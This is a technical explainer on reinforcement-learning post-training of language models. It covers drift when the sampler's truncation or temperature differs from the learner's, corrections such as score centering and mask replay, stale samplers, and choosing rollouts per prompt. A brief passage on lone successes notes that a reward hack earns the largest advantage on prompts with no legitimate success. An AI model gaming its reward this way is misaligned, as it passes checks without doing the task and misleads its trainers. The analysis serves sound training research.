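Suppose every rollout in the three-token example, where the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, has an advantage of +1. A constant advantage doesn't distinguish better tokens from worse ones, so on average it shouldn't change the model, and under exact sampling it doesn't. When the sampler draws the third token, that token's logit rises by 0.91η, and when it draws another token, the third token's logit falls by 0.09η. The rise happens in 9% of draws and the fall in 91%, so they cancel.

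With top-k set to 2, the sampler never draws the third token, and its logit only falls. In general, a constant advantage c changes each logit by an average of

ηc(μ − π)

where μ is the sampler's probability of the token and π is the learner's.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Sampler's probability with top-k 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
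| Average logit change, c = +1 | +0.07η | +0.02η | −0.09η |
| Average logit change, c = −1 | −0.07η | −0.02η | +0.09η |

A positive constant moves the learner toward the sampler, while a negative one moves it away and raises the probability of any token that the sampler never draws.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this effect drift. The sampler is a modified copy of the learner. After each update, it receives the learner's new weights and applies the same modification again, so the error can build up. Marek and Ryabinin point out that imitating a fixed model would be harmless, because the imitation would stop once the learner matched it.

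Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove the drift, because it makes the advantages sum to zero over the group but not at each position in the text. After a promising opening, most continuations succeed, so the expected advantage is positive and the learner moves toward the sampler. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative and the learner moves away from it.

### The sign law

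In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proved what they call the sign law, a rule for determining whether a constant advantage raises or lowers entropy. Applying it takes three steps.

1. Classify the sampler. It is sharper than the learner if it shifts probability toward tokens that the learner already ranks highly, as top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 all do. It is flatter if it shifts probability toward unlikely tokens, as temperatures above 1 do.
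2. Find the sign of the constant part of the advantages.
3. Under a sharper sampler, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Under a flatter sampler, both directions reverse.

A temperature above 1 combined with truncation is neither sharper nor flatter, so the law makes no prediction for it. The proof covers the average effect of a small gradient step at a single position with its own logits.

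The second step may look pointless, because the advantages in a group already sum to zero. But a loss that averages over all tokens gives long responses more weight. The constant that matters is therefore the token-weighted net advantage,

N = Σ LᵢAᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the length of response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and the sums include only responses that the trainer keeps in the loss.

In a group with four correct responses of 500 tokens each and four over-length responses of 2,000 tokens each, the average reward is 0.5. Assume the trainer doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. If it fails the over-length responses, 2,000 tokens have an advantage of +0.5 and 8,000 have −0.5, so N is (1,000 − 4,000) / 10,000, or −0.30. If it masks the over-length responses but counts them in the average, only the 2,000 tokens at +0.5 remain, so N is +0.50. With top-p sampling and a learner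 that ignores it, failing the over-length responses would raise entropy in this group and masking them would lower it.

Failing over-length responses makes N negative whenever longer responses fail more often, which is common. If the trainer instead masks over-length responses and excludes them from the average reward, the four remaining responses all have an advantage of zero, so the group's N is zero. With the same masking, N in other groups depends on whether the wrong responses that finish are longer than the correct ones. The original GRPO rule, which first averages over the tokens of each response, makes N zero if the trainer fails over-length responses. If the trainer masks them but keeps them in the average reward, the rule leaves N at +0.50 in this example.

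N accounts for only part of the drift. Failed responses tend to pass through positions where the model is less confident, and the sampler and the learner differ more at those positions. Penalties therefore push the learner away from a sharper sampler more strongly than rewards pull it back, even when N is zero. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on a 9B model, N accounted for 66% to 78% of the drift associated with failing, and this second effect accounted for the rest.

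### Tests of the sign law

Wang and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen3.5-2B on maths problems. N averaged −0.08 when they counted over-length responses as failures and +0.30 when they masked those responses but kept them in the average. The table gives the change in entropy per step, in thousandths of a nat, over runs of 10 to 15 steps.

| Sampler | Learner | Fail | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
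| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | Ignores the truncation | +11.9 | −9.4 |
| T = 0.7 | Ignores the temperature | +20.3 | −13.5 |
| T = 1.2 | Ignores the temperature | −11.6 | +21.5 |
| Exact sampling | Matches the sampler | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | Applies the same truncation | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Under truncation, the two treatments moved entropy in opposite directions, as predicted. The directions reversed at a temperature of 1.2, the only setting in the experiment that flattened the sampling distribution. In the last row, the sampler still truncates but entropy hardly changes, so truncation does no harm if the learner accounts for it.

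The changes are large for such short runs. At 0.0119 nats per step, entropy rises from 0.30 to about 0.48 nats in 15 steps. Mild truncation also has an effect. With top-p 0.99 alone, masking still made 28% as much difference as it did with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95.

Masking and failing differ in more than N, so Wang and colleagues also varied N alone. They failed all over-length responses and shifted each group's advantages by a constant proportional to its N. Across 21 truncated runs, each 0.1 reduction in N added about 0.011 nats per step to the change in entropy. Under exact sampling, the same shifts had no detectable effect.

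The direction of the effect is easier to predict than its size. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, changed in the same directions as the 2B model, but the difference between masking and failing was only about an eighth as large.

Wang and colleagues used a 9B reasoning model to test how the drift affects accuracy. They started from a checkpoint they had already trained for 20 steps with top-k 20, top-p 0.95 and no correction, then trained it for ten more steps under each rule, with four random seeds. In all runs, they counted over-length responses as failures and penalised those close to the limit.

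| Rule | Change in entropy (nats) | Held-out accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, no correction | +0.215 | 75.3 | 36.9 |
| Truncated sampling, N set to zero | +0.016 | 83.5 | 48.8 |
| Truncated sampling, learner renormalised | +0.035 | 84.2 | 50.0 |
| Exact sampling | +0.007 | 84.0 | 49.6 |

Renormalising the learner means rescaling its probabilities over the tokens the sampler could have drawn. This raised held-out accuracy by 8.8 points compared with the uncorrected rule. Accuracy improved for every seed, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.6 to 15.1 points.

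The starting checkpoint had already drifted, which probably inflates this difference. It scored 78.7%, so the uncorrected runs lost about three points and the renormalised runs gained more than five. Some of that gain may be recovery from drift during the earlier 20 steps. A run that samples consistently from the start might show a smaller benefit after ten steps.

### Why the drift can accelerate

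The drift grows with the share of probability that the sampler discards, and it also changes that share. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified position with k equally likely top tokens and many other tokens that are equally unlikely, sampled with top-k. If x is the discarded share, a constant advantage changes x at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), so x changes about 90 times faster at 0.1 than at 0.01.

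A push away from the sampler speeds up because it increases x, while a pull toward the sampler slows down because it reduces x. This asymmetry fits the long 2B runs described in the first section, where entropy exploded with failing but declined gradually with masking.

It also explains why setting N to zero isn't enough in a long training run. The remaining drift from less confident positions pushes the model away from the sampler. With N at zero, entropy still exploded, but it passed 0.5 nats at about step 34 instead of step 17. Held-out accuracy fell from 55.7% at step 25 to 23.0% at step 50.

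High entropy alone did not start this process. In another test, Wang and colleagues divided the model's logits by 1.2 before training, which raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. Entropy then passed 1.0 by step 28 under truncated sampling with N at zero, but fell back to about 0.30 under exact sampling.

Top-p is less dangerous than top-k in this respect because it can never discard more than 1 − p of the probability. Top-k has no such limit, and top-k 20 would discard nearly all of the probability if the model's distribution became flat over 150,000 tokens. With top-p 0.95 and no top-k, entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats and then fell.

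### Ways to remove the mismatch

The simplest solution is exact sampling, which requires no correction and lets the model sample rare tokens that truncation would block. But it also allows stray tokens, such as the foreign words that appeared in Microsoft AI's runs.

A team that wants to truncate the sampler's distribution can truncate the learner's in the same way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method for this called Keep Sampling Mask. At each position, the sampler records which tokens survived top-k and top-p. During the update, the learner sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the surviving tokens to sum to one. In the three-token example with top-k 2, drawing the first token with an advantage of +1 raises its logit by 0.27η, lowers the second token's by the same amount, and leaves the third token's unchanged.

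DeepSeek truncates sampling to avoid training on extremely unlikely tokens. It found that top-p with mask replay kept the model's responses in a consistent language. It published no figures for this and also rewarded language consistency directly, so it is unclear how much sampling contributed.

The learner can recompute the mask from its own logits instead of storing it. When Wang and colleagues did this, about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set of allowed tokens, because the sampler's software and the learner's software round numbers differently. They added each of these tokens back to its set.

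Score centering, the method of Marek and Ryabinin, changes the update instead of the probabilities. A token's score is the gradient of the learner's log-probability for it. At each position, the method subtracts the average score under the sampler's distribution. A constant advantage then has no effect on average, however much the sampler and learner differ. For truncated sampling, Wang and colleagues prove that the result is identical to renormalising the learner over the tokens the sampler keeps.

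Score centering is more general because it also covers other kinds of mismatch, such as a sampler that runs at lower numerical precision to save time. Computing the exact average requires the sampler's whole distribution at every position, and storing that for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the 128 most probable tokens and use the learner to approximate the rest. This performed as well as the exact version in their tests, and training time stayed within 1% of the other methods.

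They tested the method on a 30B model whose sampler ran at reduced precision. With a mild reduction, training was stable even without a correction. With a more severe one, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached a training accuracy of 52% and capped importance ratios reached 51%. With the most severe reduction, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12%, and every other method reached less than 5%. These mismatches were deliberately extreme, to stand in for milder ones over longer runs, so score centering's advantage in an ordinary run may be small.

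If the only mismatch is temperature, the learner can divide its logits by the same T as the sampler. In the runs at T = 0.7, this reduced the difference between masking and failing to 2% of its uncorrected value. If the sampler also truncates, the learner has to apply temperature and truncation in the same order as the sampler.

Temperature mismatch also harmed training in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, which trains only on correct, short responses and so gives every token a positive weight. With the learner at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.3 or 0.6 made responses far too short and reduced accuracy or made it collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising and training didn't converge. This fits the sign law, which predicts that positive updates sharpen the model at low sampling temperatures and flatten it at high ones. However, a mismatch doesn't always do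 visible damage, since the runs sampled at a temperature of 1 were stable even though they used top-p 0.95, apparently without a correction.

A team that can't modify the learner's probabilities can still adjust the advantages. Wang and colleagues tried recalculating a constant for each batch to make the estimated drift zero. The table compares this with other rules over 100 steps on the 2B model. All runs used top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 unless noted.

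| Rule | Final entropy (nats) | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, no correction (stopped at step 50) | 4.4–5.5 | 0% |
| Fail, N set to zero | 4.5–6.5 | 13–37% |
| Fail, constant recalculated for every batch | 0.14–0.20 | 69–72% |
| Learner renormalised | 0.21–0.26 | 69% |
| Exact sampling, N set to zero | 0.22–0.26 | 68–71% |

The last three rules work about equally well here, though each had only two or three runs. Renormalising removes the drift at every position, while the recalculated constant only balances it across the batch. The constant also requires an estimate of how much the sampler and the learner differ for each response, so it isn't much simpler to implement than renormalising.

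### Why importance ratios fail under truncation

An importance ratio, which is meant to correct for differences between sampler and learner, does not remove the drift caused by truncation. Truncation multiplies the probability of every remaining token by the same factor, so they all have the same ratio. In the three-token example with top-k 2, the ratio is 0.91 for both the first and second tokens. Multiplying the updates by 0.91 shrinks the drift by 9% and leaves its direction unchanged. The third token would need extra weight to balance the others, but it never appears in a rollout.

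The ratio is even closer to 1 when truncation discards little. In Wang and colleagues' 2B runs, the sampler kept 99% of the probability on average, and using exact ratios still left 98% of the difference between masking and failing. PPO-style clipping increased this difference when the trainer reused data. With four clipped updates per batch, the difference per batch was about seven times as large as with one.

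The ratio may also be wrong without anyone noticing. By default, the inference engine vLLM returns each token's probability before temperature and truncation are applied. A trainer that uses these values gets a ratio of 1 and appears to have no mismatch.

Ratios can correct for temperature because every token keeps some chance of being sampled. At T = 0.6, the sampler draws the third token with a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.09, so each draw gets a ratio of about 3.1 to compensate. Many trainers cap the ratio at 2, which brings back some of the drift.

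Ratios also help with small numerical differences, which remain even under exact sampling. Inference and training software perform the same calculation in a different order or at a different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding error can change which subnetworks the token goes through. DeepSeek-V3.2 records these choices during sampling and reuses them in the update.

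Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token-level ratio adjusts the probability of the next token given the text before it, but not for how likely that earlier text was. Exact ratios also make the gradient very noisy, because the two programs occasionally assign a token very different probabilities. On one trained mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as high with exact ratios as the corresponding bound with no correction. Practical methods therefore limit the ratio or drop tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

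### How common the mismatch is

In Wang and colleagues' survey, 55 reports and public recipes disclosed how they sampled during training. Seven of them (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch between the sampler and the learner. In five, the learner didn't account for truncation, and in two it didn't apply the sampling temperature. Two others truncated but corrected for it. This rate mostly reflects public recipes, since few reports on large models disclose the sampler.

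The survey also examined the source code of 19 trainers in 18 frameworks. Thirteen divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature, five don't, and the survey leaves one undetermined. Fewer trainers support truncation.

| What happens when the sampler truncates | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Automatic correction, for some or all kinds of truncation | AsyncGRPOTrainer in TRL, NeMo-RL, slime, prime-rl |
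| Optional correction, off by default | verl, Unsloth, SkyRL |
| The trainer rejects truncation | torchtitan |
| No correction | The other 11, including OpenRLHF, ROLL, AReaL and the standard GRPOTrainer in TRL |

The table reflects the code at the time of the survey, and several frameworks added their corrections only in 2026. Even an automatic correction can be incomplete. For example, slime's covers only top-p, and NeMo-RL's doesn't cover min-p.

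Most of the trainers without a correction don't truncate by default, so the problem appears when a user switches truncation on. It can also appear when the user hasn't chosen to truncate. From its code, Megatron-LM seems to leave top-k unspecified, in which case the inference server takes the value from the settings file that comes with the model. For Qwen3 models, that value is 20. A team therefore has to check the settings the inference engine uses as well as the training script.

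Wang and colleagues recommend logging N and a measure of how much sharper the sampler is than the learner. If entropy rises in a short run with truncated sampling but not in an otherwise identical run with exact sampling, the learner is probably ignoring the truncation.

### Samplers that lag behind the learner

A sampler can also differ from the learner because its weights are out of date. Large systems generate rollouts and compute updates at the same time, so a rollout may come from an earlier version of the model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* limits this lag to two training steps.

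Importance ratios suit this kind of mismatch because the older model could have produced any token. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues that used exact sampling, clipped ratios kept lags of up to 32 steps from changing the relation between N and entropy. When they truncated sampling, the truncation had almost as strong an effect at most lags as it did without any lag.

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* examines much longer lags. In its main experiments, Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. The sampler received new weights only at fixed intervals. The learner stayed at a temperature of 1, and every run in the table used importance ratios capped at 2.

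| Model | Refresh interval (steps) | Sampling temperature | Runs | Outcome | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 96 | 1.0 | 3 | Stable | 86% |
| 1.5B | 192 | 1.0 | 3 | Collapse by step 190 | 47–61% |
| 1.5B | 192 | 0.8 | 3 | Stable | 85–86% |
| 1.5B | 288 | 1.0 | 1 | Drop at step 190, recovery after refresh | 79% |
| 1.5B | 288 | 0.8 | 1 | Drop at step 250, recovery after refresh | 85% |
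| 7B | 144 | 1.0 | 2 | Severe drop before the first refresh | 68%, 81% |
| 7B | 144 | 0.8 | 2 | One stable, one with a temporary drop | 92%, 93% |

When the sampler's weights were refreshed every 192 steps, all three 1.5B runs at a temperature of 1 looked healthy for the first 150 steps but collapsed shortly before the refresh, which then loaded the damaged weights into the sampler. None of the three runs at 0.8 collapsed.

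Sampling at a lower temperature draws more of the tokens that the learner already gives high probability. The learner's probabilities for these tokens change more slowly than for rare ones, so the importance ratios stay closer to 1 for longer. The divergence between sampler and learner reached 1 nat per token by step 181 in the runs at a temperature of 1, but never exceeded 0.2 nats in the runs at 0.8.

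The recorded probability of each token has to account for the sampling temperature, or the ratio between the learner's and the sampler's probabilities will be wrong. With the correct probabilities recorded, the learner can stay at a temperature of 1. A single run with both the sampler and the learner at 0.8 was also stable and ended at 84%.

Lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, but those runs ended three to seven points lower. Cooling did not produce a better model than refreshing the sampler more often. Cooled runs with an interval of 192 averaged 85.7% over the last five tests, the same as uncooled runs with an interval of 96. Cooling is therefore worth considering only if refreshing the sampler takes a lot of time or compute.

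The result has several other limits:

- Cooling without importance ratios failed. All three such runs on GSM8K collapsed, even with a refresh interval of 96.
- Colder was not better. At an interval of 288, runs at 0.7 degraded earlier than the run at 0.8. On harder maths problems with a doubled learning rate, a run at 0.6 degraded earlier than the uncooled runs.
- In that harder setting, cooling to 0.8 slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The two cooled runs ended at 41% and 39%.
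- The 7B model's cooled run with an interval of 192 fell to 34% before its first refresh and then recovered.
- All the runs lasted 300 steps and used one model family.

The intervals were also far longer than the two-step limit in the Mellum2 report. These experiments don't support lowering the temperature in a system with a short lag, and the fixed-temperature comparisons showed that lowering it can reduce exploration.

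Other teams change the update instead. Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the sampler every 64 steps and found that score centering worked better with capped importance ratios than alone. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that score centering can still fail when the learner moves far from the sampler. Score centering removes the effect of a constant advantage, but the rewards still come from responses that the old model completed. A step might earn little reward because the old model couldn't continue from it successfully, even though the new model can.

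Bai and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the learner's next-token probabilities close to the sampler's. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the penalty raised the average score by 14.3% over score centering, with or without capped ratios. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead leaves a response out of the update if it has a negative advantage and the learner has moved too far from the sampler on it.

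No single measurement reliably predicted a drop in accuracy in the cooling experiments. The divergence between sampler and learner usually passed 1 nat before accuracy fell, but sometimes it did so only afterwards, and in one run that collapsed it never did. Frequent tests with the learner's current weights are more reliable, especially toward the end of a long refresh interval.

### Agents whose context changes between rollout and update

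In multi-turn training, the sampler and the learner can also receive different text. An agent that searches the web or runs programs may produce more text than fits in the model's context, so the software around it drops or summarises earlier turns. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for example, describes a setup for tool use that deletes the model's earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. If the trainer later joins all the turns into one sequence, the learner computes each token's probability from a history the model did not have when it sampled the token.

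*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the importance ratio wrong. Suppose the model chose a token with a probability of 0.2 after reading a summary, but the same weights give that token a probability of 0.5 after the full history. The ratio is 2.5, although the model hasn't changed. If the advantage is positive, the clipping rule from the first section stops the token from contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the rule doesn't limit the ratio, and the penalty is 2.5 times as strong as it should be. The error tends to grow in later turns, as the software leaves out more of the history.

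The remedy is to record the exact context the model received at each turn, including any cuts and summaries, along with the probabilities of the tokens it generated. The learner then uses the same context and computes the loss only on that turn's output. RTPO combines this with a different way of assigning credit to turns, so its reported improvements don't show how much matching the context contributes.

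## Choosing how many responses to sample per prompt

The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. At a success rate of q per rollout, these outcomes have probabilities q^G and (1 − q)^G, which leaves the chance of a mixed group from the section on temperature:

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

| Success rate per rollout | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
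| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.95 is as likely to produce a mixed group as one with a success rate of 0.05. For a hard prompt with success rate q, a 95% chance of a mixed group requires about 3/q rollouts. The exact minimum is 59 at q = 0.05 and 299 at q = 0.01.

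Larger groups don't produce more successes per rollout, though. At a success rate of 0.05, 512 rollouts produce about 26 successes whether the team samples eight responses for each of 64 prompts or 64 responses for each of eight prompts. Either way, nearly all of these successes are in mixed groups. Two-thirds of the groups of eight are wasted, but those groups contain only failures.

### The weight of a lone success

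Suppose exactly one rollout in a group succeeds. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the group-relative rule gives the success an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

and each failure an advantage of −1/√(G − 1). The success gets +2.65 in a group of eight, +7.94 in a group of 64 and +22.6 in a group of 512. But its weight in the group average is only 1/G, so its contribution to that average falls from 0.33 to 0.12 to 0.04.

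Whether a larger group strengthens a rare success therefore depends on what else the team changes. If the team goes from eight rollouts per prompt to 64 and keeps the same prompts in each step, the model finds rare successes eight times as often, but each lone success counts for about 38% as much. If the team makes the same increase but uses fewer prompts to keep the total number of rollouts constant, rare successes are as frequent as before and each lone one counts three times as much.

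This amplification comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If a team only subtracts the mean, a lone success gets nearly the same advantage in a group of eight (0.88) as in a group of 64 (0.98).

A behaviour also gets the large advantage only if it earns reward when nothing else in the group does. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, an unusual proof of it gets an advantage of about +1, like any other correct answer. But a reward hack gets the full √(G − 1) on a prompt where no response succeeds legitimately (see the section on reward hacks).

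### The case for hundreds of rollouts

An update also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody sampled. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue for very large groups on these grounds. They analyse one update at a single position, where every token is either correct or incorrect. Sampled tokens earn +1 or −1, and unsampled tokens earn 0. If Q is the total probability of the correct tokens, their model makes the change in Q proportional to

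(1 − S)(1 − Q)A + (1 + S)QB + S(QU₋ − (1 − Q)U₊)

S is the probability of the sampled correct tokens minus that of the sampled incorrect ones. The other letters are sums of squared probabilities: A for sampled correct tokens, B for sampled incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ for unsampled correct and incorrect tokens.

The terms with A and B are never negative, because rewarding correct tokens and penalising incorrect ones can only raise Q. The last term can be negative because, when S is positive, the update lowers the logit of every unsampled token, including the correct ones. With G rollouts, a token with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^G on average to the sums over unsampled tokens, so this side effect shrinks as G grows. For a token with probability 0.01, the average contribution is 146 times smaller with 512 rollouts than with 16.

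The argument is much weaker for whole responses than for single tokens, since 512 samples cover a negligible part of the possible solutions to a maths problem. Group size also has little effect on the average direction of the update. It has none if the trainer only subtracts the group mean, because the average update is then (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient for any group size G of two or more. A correct response loses probability in steps that miss it and gains probability in steps that sample it. Larger groups make these swings smaller, which matters because a response whose probability falls low enough may never be sampled again.

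Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5B NVIDIA model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. They continued training with either 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts or 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts.

| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Rollouts drawn | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
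| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The larger groups of responses did better in less time, but by small margins. Their average advantage was a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test results, compared at about 140 hours of training each. The maths gain came mostly from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 57.5%. Accuracy on AMC and MATH fell slightly.

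The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the number of rollouts in each update grew eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536, and the team raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. A run with 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 prompts would have separated the effect of group size from that of batch size.

The efficiency gains are larger. The share of rollouts in mixed groups rose from 41% to 62%, and the same hardware generated 72 rollouts per second instead of 37, because sampling many responses to one prompt uses the processors more fully. Over the whole training loop, the rollout rate rose by about 48%. However, 38% of the rollouts were still in uniform groups of 512. Even a prompt with a 1% success rate would almost always produce a mixed group of that size, so most of these rollouts must have come from prompts that the model solves almost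 always or almost never.

### Comparisons from 1 to 128 rollouts

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7B Qwen2.5 models on maths, sampling 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses per problem. After the same number of distinct training problems, the models trained with 32 responses made the fewest errors on 500 held-out problems. However, sampling 32 responses took about eight times as much compute per problem as sampling four. At equal compute, the best number of responses per problem grew with the compute budget.

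Larger groups are therefore one way to get more out of a limited set of problems, and repeating the problems is another. Tan and colleagues also found that repeating a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as using proportionally more distinct problems, though overfitting appeared at 100 repetitions. A team short of problems could use extra compute for more passes instead of more rollouts, but Tan and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

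In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models to judge whether content breaks a policy. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with eight rollouts per prompt to 0.18 with 16, 0.31 with 32 and 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 with eight rollouts to 0.63 with 32 and then stayed level.

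The drop at 128 may be noise, since other F1 scores for the same task in the study have confidence intervals of about ±0.1. The rise is less likely to be noise, but either larger groups or larger batches could have caused it, because Liu and colleagues at Meta don't specify whether the batch size stayed fixed as the groups grew. In a separate test on the same task, increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. If the batches grew with the groups, the larger batches could explain much of the rise.

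Small models trained on easier maths gained less. Xie, Hu and colleagues trained three models on two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with 32 prompts per step in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | 1 rollout | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 48 | 56 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 56 | 64 | 63 |
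| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 65 | 71 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 31 | 33 | 37 |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 19 | 21 | 23 |

The runs with one rollout actually sampled eight, used all eight to compute the advantage, and trained on only the first, so going from one to eight required no extra sampling. Increasing the number from eight to 64 required eight times as much sampling and changed accuracy by four points or less in five of the six cases.

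Accuracy rose more on the training problems than on the test problems in all six cases, so part of what the models learned from the extra rollouts was specific to the training problems. For Llama on MATH, going from one rollout to 64 raised training accuracy from 51% to 77% and test accuracy from 31% to 37%.

Xie and colleagues also tried nine ways of dividing a fixed total of 256 rollouts per step, from one prompt with 256 rollouts to 256 prompts with one each. Using 32 prompts with eight rollouts each was best or close to best for every model and dataset. It raised test accuracy by one to 16 points compared with using 256 prompts with one rollout each.

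They report that one fresh rollout and the stored rewards of seven earlier ones can replace eight fresh rollouts with no loss of accuracy. That would save most of the sampling compute, but it is hard to reconcile with the table, where training on one rollout with a baseline of eight fresh ones gave lower accuracy. The method needs a test on the team's own model before it replaces ordinary groups.

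### Why the benefit varies

A model's success rates explain part of the disagreement. In the study by Xie and colleagues, even the simplest recipe, with one rollout and no baseline, brought the models to between 45% and 60% on the GSM8K test problems. Many prompts probably soon reached success rates at which a group of eight nearly always contains both correct and incorrect responses. On MATH, by contrast, OLMo's accuracy started at 19%, and no group size raised it above 23%. That starting average can include many problems that the model never solves, and it learns no more from 64 failed attempts at such a problem than from eight.

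For Meta's first task, the team sampled six responses to each of 677 training examples, and the responses disagreed on only 61 of them. Sampling more responses per example would produce disagreement on more of the examples. But training on just those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set, so choosing suitable prompts can be an alternative to sampling more responses, and one that takes less compute.

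The effect of group size also depends on how much room the model has to improve. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models to locate the button or menu item that an instruction refers to. With eight responses per prompt, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 68.4% for a 3B model and from 69.2% to 70.5% for a 7B model. The stronger starting model gained less. If the whole training stage adds one or two points, changing the group size is unlikely to add many more.

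The reward in that project also had six levels, depending on how far a click landed from the target's edge. Eight clicks that all miss can therefore earn different rewards, so the formula for right-or-wrong rewards understates how often a small group is useful.

Much of the remaining difference between results comes from what each team held fixed. Larger groups look best when runs are compared at the same number of distinct prompts, because that comparison doesn't count the extra sampling. They look worse when the total number of rollouts is fixed, because the model sees fewer prompts in each step (see the section on fair comparisons).

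To choose a group size, a team can sample 64 responses to each of a few hundred training prompts and apply the formula to the success rates.

- If most rates lie between 20% and 80%, groups of eight or 16 are enough to get mixed rewards.
- If many lie between 1% and 10%, groups of 64 or more are worth testing, provided that the batch still contains a reasonable variety of prompts.
- If most prompts have no successes in 64 attempts, easier prompts will probably help more than larger groups.

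Scoring the responses also takes compute. At Meta, the capacity of the language model that graded the reasoning limited how many rollouts the team could use.

### Diversity and problems the model could already solve

Large groups might protect pass@k because they are more likely to include a rare correct solution, which training then reinforces. *BroRL* supports this with a simulation of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens lost probability during training when groups were small, but all of them gained probability when groups were very large, at up to 51,200 draws per step.

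Liu and colleagues tested the language models in that study only on pass@1, so no such result exists for them. They point out that pass@k equals 1 − (1 − Q)^k when a response is correct with probability Q, so raising Q on every problem also raises pass@k. But average accuracy can rise while Q falls on some problems. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on one problem and falls from 0.05 to 0.001 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 0.28 to 0.45, while average pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.53.

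Given the formula for mixed groups, large groups should slow the loss of problems that the model solves at least once in every G attempts or so, but they can do little for problems it solves less often. At a success rate of 0.05, a group of eight gives no signal about two times out of three, so updates from other prompts can erode the model's ability to solve the problem without any correction. A group of 64 nearly always contains a success. At a success rate of 0.001, even a group of 512 has about a 60% chance of containing no success.

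Larger groups also don't stop the model from favouring its most common correct method. Every correct response in a group gets the same advantage, so a method that appears in 40 responses gets more total reinforcement than one that appears in two. Yao and colleagues found a drop in pass@256 on MATH-500 after training with eight rollouts per prompt. Repeating that experiment with 64 and 512 rollouts would show how much of the drop comes from small groups.

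### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

With a fixed group size, the model samples as many responses to a prompt it has mastered as to one it rarely solves. The simplest remedy is to drop the mastered prompts. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) did this with a 3B search agent, using five rollouts per question. Removing questions that all five rollouts answered correctly, before the next round of training, raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 43.2% to 44.0%. However, five correct rollouts are weak evidence of mastery, because a question the model answers correctly 80% of the time would still be removed about a third of the time.

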